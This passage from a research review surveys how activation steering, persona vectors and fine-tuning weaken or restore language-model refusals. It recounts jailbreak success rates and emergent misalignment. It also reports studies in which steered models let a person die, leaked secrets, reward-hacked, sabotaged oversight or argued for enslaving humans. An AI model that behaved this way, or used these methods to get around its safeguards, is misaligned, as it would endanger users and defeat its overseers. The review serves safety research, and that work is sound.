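which returns the component along the refusal direction r̂ to its unsteered value and leaves the rest of the steered activation alone. If refusals come back, the vector had weakened this signal somewhere along the way, whether by overlap, dilution or an effect in later layers. If they don't, the damage lies elsewhere, for example in another refusal direction or in the competition between first tokens.

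The same replacement with the harmfulness direction would test whether JSON steering makes harmful requests look harmless to the model. Researchers could find the parts of the network responsible by restoring individual attention heads or MLPs to their unsteered outputs, much as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal vectors. The "brand identity" feature would be a good place to start, since it is highly effective and has no obvious connection to refusal. If it works through the same components as a refusal vector, the two share a mechanism despite their near-zero cosine similarity.

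## Truthfulness, bias and other attributes coupled to refusal

Steering a model to be more truthful can weaken its refusals. A developer might not check for this, because making a model more truthful sounds like a safety improvement. In one experiment, steering for truthfulness led Llama-3-8B to answer three quarters of the harmful requests in a test set. In other experiments, reducing false or invented statements barely affected refusals, or even strengthened them. The two behaviours are coupled, but whether greater truthfulness weakens or strengthens refusals depends on the data, the method and the model.

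### Steering towards truthfulness

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, first tested two existing methods for making models more truthful. Inference-time intervention steers attention heads linked to factual answers. TruthX uses an autoencoder to learn a "truthful" direction and applies it while the model runs. Both methods improved Llama-3-8B's answers on TruthfulQA, but they also raised its attack success rate on AdvBench and StrongREJECT.

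The researchers then looked for a single direction for hallucination, the habit of stating false or invented things as fact. They fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, but restricted the change to the matrix that produces an MLP's output, and to the simplest form such a change can take. For an input x, the fine-tuned matrix adds

ΔW x = (a · x) b

where training sets the vectors a and b. Whatever the input, the result is a multiple of b, so the change works like a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token. Multiplying it by a positive α makes the model less truthful, and a negative α makes it more truthful.

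| α | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Accuracy, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 14.4% |
| −1 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| −2 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| −3 | 27.9% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| −4 | 68.7% | 61.3% | 23.0% |
| −5 | 74.8% | 66.5% | 26.1% |

Mild steering had little effect on accuracy or safety. Between 0 and −2, accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points and attack success on AdvBench by 1.4. The next step, to −3, added 4.6 points of accuracy and 25.7 points of attack success. We'd expect such a jump if most harmful requests start well above the model's threshold for refusing. A developer who tested this vector only at −2 would have little warning of the jump at −3.

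It is hard to tell whether reversing the sign reverses the effect, because the drop from 0.8% to 0.2% at α = 1 is only about three answers out of 500, and the rate can't fall much further.

The experiment has no random-vector control. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama models with random vectors, the models gave harmful answers in only a few per cent of trials, so general disturbance probably can't explain a rate of 74.8%. However, nobody has compared the sizes of the disturbances in the two experiments. In another test from the same paper as this experiment, the unsteered model scores 34.8% on a standard multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so the 14.4% accuracy figure must come from a stricter or different way of scoring.

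Mahmoud and colleagues print some harmful answers that begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm't excited" and "I'm'd be happy". These look like a refusal and an acceptance run together, which fits the idea that much of the damage from steering occurs in the first few tokens.

The problem also affects larger models. With inference-time intervention, attack success on AdvBench was 26.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 8.9% for the 13-billion one and 20.6% for the 70-billion one. There is no clear trend with size. The 13-billion model had the lowest rate of the three on AdvBench but the highest on StrongREJECT, at 23.6%.

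### Attention heads that serve both behaviours

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for attention heads that contribute to both hallucination and refusal. They gave the model 800 TruthfulQA questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They then silenced one head at a time and measured how much the log-probability of each answer fell:

C = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer)

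A positive C means the head supports wrong answers. The researchers found refusal heads the same way, using 157 harmful requests and replacing the two answers with a refusal and a harmful reply. Some heads appeared in both groups. Steering towards truthfulness weakened both the heads that support wrong answers and refusal heads.

If a head really does both jobs, a truthfulness vector could weaken refusal without any overlap with the refusal direction.

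The researchers replaced the activations of the 20 heads with the strongest overlap, out of 1,024 in the model, and attack success rose sharply. They also strengthened heads that work against refusal in the same test, so the 20 heads may not account for the whole rise. The result confirms that the 20 heads matter for refusal, but the researchers had selected them partly for that reason. To show that hallucination and refusal share a mechanism, they would also need to show that silencing these heads makes the model more truthful, and that silencing refusal heads outside the overlap doesn't.

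The researchers' method of finding the heads could also exaggerate the overlap. In both searches, the model had to reply with the letter A or B, so a head that helps it choose a letter might score highly in both. The 157 harmful requests were ones that the model had already answered under truthfulness steering, and this selection favours heads that the steering affects. Shared heads are a plausible explanation for the trade-off, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for the trade-off.

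### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

If hallucination and refusal share attention heads, ordinary fine-tuning for accuracy could weaken refusal too. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmless commonsense questions using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Attack success on AdvBench rose only from 0.8% to 2.9%. When harmful instructions with harmful answers made up a tenth of the training data, attack success reached 55.2%.

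The researchers tried to prevent this by protecting the features involved in refusal:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads and examined the heads that seemed to serve both behaviours.
2. They picked the features that contributed most to refusals of about 200 harmful requests, and discarded any that also contributed to wrong answers.
3. At each training step, they removed the part of the update that lay in the space S spanned by the remaining features:

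g⊥ = g − Π_S(g)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction of the update, and Π_S(g) is its projection onto S. The step resembles projection removal for a steering vector, but it acts on changes to the weights and can cover many directions at once.

With this protection, attack success was 0.6% after fine-tuning on harmless data and 4.0% after fine-tuning on the mixture. Average accuracy on seven tasks was less than two points lower than with unprotected LoRA. When the researchers protected randomly chosen features instead, attack success was 3.1% with harmless data and 40.0% with the mixture, so restricting training arbitrarily doesn't explain the benefit.

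The protected model also scored 36.5% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, slightly above the original model's 34.8%. So a model can become a little more truthful without losing its refusals. But protecting refusal features should help whether or not they share attention heads with hallucination, so this result doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model can avoid a false statement by giving the right answer or by admitting that it doesn't know. Admitting ignorance is a kind of refusal, so steering that encourages it might also strengthen safety refusals.

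Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four similar questions. In one set, the first question asks for a fictional character's phone number, which nobody could know, and the second asks for a private person's number, which the model should withhold. The other two are close rewordings that the model can answer. They used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each that they had trained to refuse for both reasons. They kept only sets on which all six models behaved as intended.

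The direction for each kind of refusal is the difference in means between the refused and the answerable questions. At the layer where the directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. In two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72.

Son and colleagues then split each direction into a common part and a specific part. Let k and s be the unit vectors for knowledge and safety refusals, and c their cosine. The common direction m lies halfway between them, and the part of k along m has length

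k · m = √((1 + c)/2)

while the remainder has length √((1 − c)/2). For the measured cosines, this gives common parts of 0.92 to 0.95 and specific parts of 0.32 to 0.39. The common part looks dominant, but the split adds nothing to the cosine itself. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a common part of 0.71.

Some of the similarity may come from the questions. In an example the researchers used to guide the rewording, both refused questions are about a person and both answerable ones are about an institution. The difference between people and institutions would then appear in both directions, even though it is unrelated to refusal. Still, adding either direction to the activations made the models refuse questions they would otherwise answer. The effect was strong in Llama, moderate in Qwen and weak in Gemma.

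The common direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and lowered those of words such as "sure". The two kinds of refusal differed markedly only in the last few layers, where one favoured words about availability and uncertainty and the other favoured words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first selects refusal and then selects a reason. If so, a vector that makes a model admit ignorance less often could also weaken its safety refusals, because both depend on the first step.

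The two kinds of refusal differ, however. A linear classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers infer that safety refusals rely more on what the two kinds share. But a badly placed classification threshold could also lower accuracy, even if the classifier's direction were right.

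Steering results from Joad and colleagues fit this pattern of partial overlap. Their directions for many kinds of refusal had nearly the same effect at high strength. At moderate strength, refusals rose steeply with the directions for safety and content policy, and more gradually with those for missing abilities and missing information.

Training a model to refuse one kind of request can also affect how often it refuses the other. When Son and colleagues trained the three models to decline questions they couldn't answer, refusals of AdvBench requests rose by 10 to 13 percentage points. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 26% to 60% in Llama and from 35% to 55% in Qwen, but fell in Gemma. The AdvBench figures are only a rough guide, because Son and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 21% for the original Llama-3-8B, while Mahmoud and colleagues found that this model answered fewer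 than 1% of AdvBench requests harmfully. The two groups must have used very different prompts or standards of judgement.

### Adding a hallucination vector during fine-tuning

Preventative steering adds a persona vector for an unwanted trait while a model is being fine-tuned on data that would teach it that trait. Persona vectors come from contrasting answers that show a trait with answers that don't. Because the vector already supplies some of the trait, the weights don't have to change as much to produce it. Researchers then remove the vector, which should leave a model with less of the trait than fine-tuning alone would have produced.

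In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also changes refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination or sycophancy, and added the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table compares the results at strengths 0 and 3.

| Model | Attack success on HarmBench, hallucination | Hallucination score at strength 3 | Attack success on HarmBench, sycophancy |
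|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector restored refusals far more than it reduced hallucination. Most of the change in refusals had happened by a steering strength of 1.25, when every model still scored above 96% for hallucination. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed and the answers stayed coherent, so a developer who checked only knowledge, coherence and hallucination would have missed the effect on safety.

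Here, a measure against hallucination made the models refuse more harmful requests, the opposite of what Mahmoud and colleagues found. But fine-tuning on the hallucination data had itself destroyed much of the models' safety, as shown by their far lower attack success rates after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from preventing that damage. This is useful to someone who has to fine-tune on such data, but it doesn't show that steering against hallucination would make an intact model safer. Tang and colleagues did subtract the vectors from the original models, but they measured only the traits and the coherence of the answers, not refusals.

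The study ran each setting only once. In Llama, the attack success rate fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25 and then rose to 22.0%, which could be a real effect of strong steering or variation between runs. The study also had no random-vector control. Any vector added during fine-tuning might interfere with learning and so preserve some of the original refusals. The models still learned to hallucinate, which makes this less likely, but the interference could affect refusal more than hallucination.

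The results also varied by safety test. On the two Qwen models, the hallucination vector brought attack success on HarmBench and StrongREJECT close to zero, but the models still complied with roughly 25 to 43% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. For sycophancy, even the direction of the change depended on the test. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench score did not change, the StrongREJECT score improved from 67% to 61%, and compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%.

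### Why the sign might change

*From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (2025) also found that reducing hallucination made models safer, this time in models that take images as well as text. Two methods that change how a model selects each token, without adding a steering vector, lowered one jailbreak's success rate against LLaVA-1.5 from 82.2% to 34.8% and 30.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration for theirs, although they found the opposite effect.

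The disagreement probably arises because "less hallucination" can mean two things. If the contrast data consists of invented answers and admissions of ignorance, steering away from hallucination makes the model more likely to decline to answer. Its safety refusals should also become stronger, given the common direction that Son and colleagues found. But if "truthful" means answering correctly and withholding nothing harmless, as Mahmoud and colleagues define it, steering towards truthfulness may make the model more likely to answer everything.

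This explanation fits the results of Tang and colleagues better than those of Mahmoud and colleagues. Mahmoud and colleagues got their direction by training on wrong answers to TruthfulQA. A wrong answer is neither a refusal nor an admission of ignorance, so it isn't obvious why reversing that direction should favour compliance. Researchers could test the explanation by building both hallucination vectors in the same intact model and comparing them with the direction that knowledge and safety refusals share. If the explanation is right, the persona vector should point against the shared direction and the TruthfulQA vector along it.

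TruthfulQA scores fell when Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, so truthfulness and refusal also can't simply be opposite ends of one scale. If they were, weakening refusal would make a model more truthful. How truthfulness steering affects refusal is therefore a poor guide to how refusal steering affects truthfulness.

### Side effects across nine perspectives

Since these experiments used different data, models and judges, it helps to apply the same tests to many vectors. Siu and colleagues did this with the SteeringSafety benchmark, which uses 18 datasets to cover nine aspects of safety, or "perspectives":

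- refusal
- implicit bias, or reliance on stereotypes when answering questions
- explicit bias, or agreement with toxic statements about groups
- intrinsic hallucination, or contradicting the text that a user supplies
- extrinsic hallucination, or making unsupported claims
- social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations unnecessarily
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and subtle changes to a user's stated opinion
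- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to weaken refusal, to reduce each kind of hallucination and to reduce each kind of bias. They didn't test steering that strengthens refusal, because it tends to make a model refuse everything. For each intervention, they computed

Entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y_steered − y)² )

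where y is the score on a dataset before steering, y_steered is the score afterwards, and the sum runs over the n datasets outside the target perspective. Suppose steering changes one of four scores by 10 points and leaves the others alone. The entanglement is √(100/4) = 5, the same as if all four had changed by 5. It also stays the same if the changes are improvements.

To recover the sign, the researchers split the square of this number into a harmful and a beneficial part. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. Harmful changes made up about half of the total but 84.3% of the entanglement, so they were typically larger than the beneficial ones.

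The table gives the average entanglement in percentage points, with the harmful share in brackets. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harm.

| Behaviour measured | When weakening refusal | When reducing hallucination | When reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | target | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | target |
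| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

Weakening refusal had much larger side effects than the other interventions, especially on social behaviours. The scoring may explain part of this, because a model that declines a request has little chance to flatter the user or prolong the conversation. Reasoning barely changed in any of the tests.

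Siu and colleagues found that steering against hallucination or bias changed refusal by less than one point on average. Their steering was much milder than that of Mahmoud and colleagues, which may explain why Mahmoud and colleagues found a much larger effect. Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and strength that noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, with a limit of 0.1 on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their results are probably best compared with the first two steps in the earlier table, where attack success on AdvBench rose by only about a point.

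The tests were also lenient in two other ways. They included no jailbreaks, although jailbreaks made other vectors far more dangerous in Li and colleagues' experiments. They also limited each answer to 64 tokens. Korznikov and colleagues saw steered models open with a disclaimer and then comply, and a short limit could cut off such an answer before it becomes harmful.

Without the limit on divergence, steering against hallucination or refusal had stronger effects on its target, but entanglement often more than doubled. Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which drops the limit but applies the vector only to prompts whose activations resemble a chosen pattern. This usually reduced the side effects. But in Llama-3.1-8B, conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination still left the model partly jailbroken, more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgements. Mahmoud and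 colleagues found an effect on refusal in the same direction in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

### Differences between methods and models

The five steering methods in the benchmark differ both in how they find a direction and in how they apply it. Two of them take a difference in means and remove that direction from the activations, with or without a correction for its normal level. These were by far the best at weakening refusal for a given amount of entanglement. Where they found a usable direction, their ratios of effectiveness to entanglement ranged from 4.6 to 9.7, while no other method exceeded 0.9. (Effectiveness here is the share of the gap to the highest possible score that steering closes.)

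That ranking didn't hold for other targets. For hallucination in Llama, the best ratio, 1.76, came from a method that adds the direction along which activations vary most. For bias, a related method that uses differences between random pairs of activations did best in Gemma and Qwen, though no method closed more than 20% of the gap.

The same kind of steering could also have opposite side effects in different models. Reducing intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Weakening refusal made Llama much more explicitly biased and much worse at moral judgements but hardly affected Qwen on either measure. So weakening refusal doesn't necessarily make a model more prejudiced or less moral in other respects.

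Steering could also move closely related attributes in opposite directions. In Qwen, reducing implicit bias sometimes increased explicit bias. In a separate test, steering Llama towards better moral judgements improved them by up to 21.2%. Two of the methods also reduced intrinsic hallucination but increased both kinds of bias.

Siu and colleagues present all these results as descriptive and don't infer causes, but they consider several explanations for the differences between methods. A difference in means may work best when one direction cleanly separates the contrasting examples, as it roughly does for refusal. Methods based on variation may capture more diffuse attributes, such as hallucination, but also more unrelated information. Adding a vector at only a few tokens may limit both its intended effect and its side effects.

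The ranking of the methods varies by target, which the researchers would not expect if any one of these explanations were sufficient on its own. To establish a cause, someone would have to identify the features that two behaviours share in a particular model and show that the steering vector changes the second behaviour by acting on those features.

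## Personas and broad misalignment

A steering vector could also change many behaviours at once by changing the character the model is playing. A decent professional usually tells the truth, treats people well and won't help with a crime. If a model represents that sort of character partly as one direction, pushing its activations the opposite way should make it less honest, less kind and less likely to refuse to help with a crime.

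In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that, roughly, a language model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, from real people to fictional robots, as it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains.

### From traits to characters

In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced the persona vectors that Tang and colleagues later added during fine-tuning. Each vector is the difference in mean activations between answers to prompts that encourage a trait and answers to prompts that discourage it. According to Marks and colleagues' summary of the original results, adding a vector for evil, sycophancy or hallucination produced the matching behaviour. System prompts, examples and fine-tuning data could also strengthen or weaken these representations.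 The vector for evil broke down into sparse autoencoder features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, so a single trait seems to combine several simpler parts.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, with five system prompts per role. Another model checked which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers. They then found the direction along which the resulting vectors varied most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to reviewers, analysts and consultants. The default Assistant lay close to the end with the reviewers, analysts and consultants.

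They defined the assistant axis as

axis = mean(h as the Assistant) − mean(h in other roles)

At least part of the axis seems to predate safety training. When Lu and colleagues added it to two base models, which had only learned to predict text, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose.

### Moving along the assistant axis

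Steering the three chat models slightly away from the Assistant made them more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as a debugger, an unsteered Qwen model still gave its name as Qwen, while the steered one introduced itself as a software developer called Alex Carter. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues then tested 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply. These succeeded in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, while the same requests without a jailbreak succeeded in 0.5% to 4.5%. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers much rarer but increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. Adding the refusal direction, by contrast, makes models decline harmless requests too.

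Steering away from the Assistant raised the success of these jailbreaks only slightly. They already worked most of the time, so there was little room for an increase. But another test also suggests that leaving the Assistant persona isn't harmful in itself. The researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for only 15 to 27% of the variation. The model was about equally far from the Assistant when playing an angel or a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as a demon.

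Models also move along the axis without any steering. In simulated conversations about coding and writing they stayed near the Assistant, but they drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h' = h − min(v · h − τ, 0) v

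Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. With τ = 5, a projection of 3 rises to 5, and a projection of 8 stays the same.

Capping 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold partly for their results on these tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be somewhat smaller. All the jailbreaks worked by changing the model's persona, the kind of attack capping should handle best.

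### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that results from narrow training. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions and sometimes argued for enslaving humans.

The persona account explains this by treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model initially gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious programmer would add a security hole 60% of the time, and a well-meaning one would do so by accident 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a single insecure answer raises the probability of malice to

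(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.23

If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have written it, so the probability would have stayed at 1%. Fine-tuning shows the same pattern, though it doesn't literally apply this formula. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same insecure code don't become broadly misaligned when the training prompts ask for it.

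Many kinds of bad training data can cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset had this effect. To see what the resulting models had in common, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning, then steered with the top 1,000.

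The most effective feature, called "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It became more active in every misaligned model examined, whatever the training data. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering away from it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

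Soligo and colleagues (2025) also found that emergent misalignment has similar linear representations in models trained on different subjects, according to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). Soligo's team didn't use autoencoders, so the similarity is unlikely to be an artifact of that method.

Harmful training also weakens the usual persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes the features whose activity fell most in the fine-tuned GPT-4o models. The feature that fell most is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning it back up reduced misalignment scores to below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making their answers incoherent. But turning down many of the most protective features in the original model did little to misalign it,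 which fits the finding that characters far from the Assistant can be harmless.

### Broad misalignment by steering alone

Vetter and colleagues tested whether features like these also control misconduct in open models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They compared each model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, to cancel out changes caused by the subject itself. Training on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

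Next they picked 126 features that looked relevant and added them, one at a time, to the well-behaved models. They asked each of eight open-ended questions 30 times and counted an answer only if it was misaligned and coherent. About 20% of the features produced misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced such answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

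Random features from the same pool had almost no effect. Across three of the models, their average best rate was between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, autoencoder features were about as good as random vectors at making Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests. The steering strengths and tests differed, but the contrast suggests that general disturbance can stop a model from refusing harmful requests without giving it a malicious character.

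Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tried to reproduce the whole effect of harmful fine-tuning with one steering vector per layer. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran both it and the original on 6,000 coding requests without answers, and averaged the difference in activations:

v = mean(h_fine-tuned − h_original)

They added this vector to the original model at strength 3, in two to four neighbouring layers, while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. The table shows how often each model gave a coherent, harmful answer to 313 StrongREJECT requests.

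| Model | Steered layers | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11–13 | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11–12 | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22–25 | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22–25 | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16–19 | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11–13 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

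On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, steering gave rates between 15% and 62%. In Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice also raised the rates on both tests.

Steering did more damage than fine-tuning in every model, but a strength of 3 means adding three times the average change that fine-tuning had caused. Small differences between settings may also mean little, because Cao and colleagues report 33.5% elsewhere for Qwen3.5-27B with apparently the same layers and strength that gave 23.3% in the table.

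As a control, the researchers built a vector in the same way from secure code. Qwen3.5-27B steered with this vector gave no harmful answers to the 613 requests in the two sets, and nearly all its answers were coherent. This makes it unlikely that just any fine-tuning vector would have the same effect. However, the researchers didn't match the two vectors in length, so the secure-code vector may have steered the model less strongly.

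The choice of test is a bigger problem, because the vector might make a model answer harmful requests by opposing a refusal direction, without changing its persona. Cao and colleagues note that models in the original work on emergent misalignment could become malicious in open-ended conversation and still refuse direct harmful requests. Their own results show that a vector from narrow harmful training can weaken refusal across many subjects. Vetter and colleagues' results on open-ended questions are better evidence that steering alone can change a model's character.

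### Steering towards automated grading

A vector with no obvious moral content can also change a model's behavior. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen3.6-27B with a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that a script would check the answer, and the other that a person would evaluate it. The researchers added the vector at layer 36 for every token.

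Steering towards the script made the model more likely to let a person die in a test where it acted as a company's agent, and to leak company secrets. The steered model also gave more false answers on TruthfulQA and was less agreeable. Steering towards the human evaluator mostly had the opposite effects. Steering in either direction slightly lowered the model's scores in a mathematics competition.

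Steering had mixed effects on the model's behavior. Steering towards the script made the model kill and seek power more often in text adventure games, but deceive and manipulate less. It also slightly reduced blackmail in another agent test. Steering towards the human evaluator increased sycophancy and, on one coding benchmark, cheating. Refusals of harmful requests didn't clearly change in either direction, although the researchers are less confident in that result.

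A commenter on the post pointed out that the prompts differed in both the evaluator and the grading criterion, since the script checked whether an answer was correct while the person judged its overall quality. The commenter made a separate vector for each difference and removed from each vector the part it shared with the other. Each cell in the table compares steering towards the human or quality side with steering towards the script or correctness side. The agent tests used a steering strength of 0.1, and the other two tests used 0.3.

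| Vector | Lets a person die | Leaks secrets | Reward-hacking gap | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 5 → 32 | 88.1% → 79.6% |
| Type of evaluator only | 72% → 72% | 72% → 72% | 8 → 30 | 87.6% → 83.2% |
| Grading criterion only | 56% → 78% | 50% → 92% | 11 → 16 | 86.3% → 82.5% |
| Random | 66% → 72% | 78% → 62% | 17 → 14 | 85.3% → 85.7% |

The reward-hacking gap is larger when an answer scores well under the stated grading rule but is otherwise poor.

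The replication supports most of the original findings, but harm in the agent tests was associated with the grading criterion, and reward hacking mainly with the type of evaluator. The commenter also links truthfulness to the type of evaluator, but the two vectors changed it by almost the same amount. The leaking result is weak because a random vector changed the leaking rate by 16 points, as much as the original vector did. At a strength of 0.3, the random vector changed it by 46 points, which makes the agent tests unreliable at that strength.

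Another commenter suggested that training has linked the word "human" with honest and cooperative behaviour, so that steering away from human evaluation produces the opposite persona. To test this, the researchers made a vector by contrasting prompts that mentioned a human evaluator with prompts that mentioned none. In the agent tests, steering towards the human side improved behaviour, as expected under this explanation, but steering away didn't make it worse. They conclude that the harm comes mostly from the idea of an automated grader.

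That test is also inconclusive. The vectors for adding a human evaluator and for adding an automated one had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so both probably include a large component that represents being graded at all. Steering away from the human-evaluator vector would also remove that component, which could hide a harmful effect.

A third explanation is that automated grading makes a situation look like a game or a test with nothing real at stake. The model's written reasoning on TruthfulQA offers some support. In some false answers, it identified the correct answer but chose a common misconception, reasoning that trivia tests often reward those. A game-like setting could also explain why violence increased but deception didn't. The original vector had cosine similarities of only 0.018 with the commenter's vector for ruthless behaviour and 0.005 with the one for exploiting loopholes,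 so it doesn't seem to represent bad intentions directly.

### Persona or refusal?

The persona account predicts that steering can cause misconduct even on questions that don't call for a refusal. If steering caused harm only by suppressing refusal, it should have little effect on those questions. Several results support the persona account. Vetter and colleagues' features made models give malicious answers to open-ended questions, and the automated-grading vector changed violence and honesty without a clear change in refusals.

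Even stronger evidence comes from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request and had never given safety training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that training on wrong advice made this version about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Loss of refusal can't explain that, because the model hardly ever refused requests to begin with.

The persona account explains some of the refusal data less well. When Li, Yang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards conscientiousness, the vector's overlap with the refusal direction, rather than the trait's meaning, predicted the harm.

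The evidence also fits a collection of different bad characters better than a single direction from good to bad. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found ten related but distinct features that strongly controlled misalignment. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. In Vetter and colleagues' study, the three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B produced megalomania, rigid views about gender and calls for mass mobilisation. Features that caused misconduct in an aligned model couldn't always be used to correct a misaligned one.

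Personas and refusal may also change together, since harmful fine-tuning weakened refusal features and strengthened malicious ones. Researchers could separate their effects by removing several refusal directions from a persona vector, restoring the vector's original length, and testing the model again on harmful requests and open-ended questions. If the vector changes the persona, the model should still misbehave on open-ended questions even if it refuses harmful requests again.

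Some models trained to cheat have not shown the broad misconduct that training on insecure code produces, which is also hard to explain if cheating is evidence of a bad character. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, but it scored zero on their main misalignment test. A comment on *RL creates split personas* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4.8 learned to seek reward from a broad range of cheats without becoming emergently misaligned.

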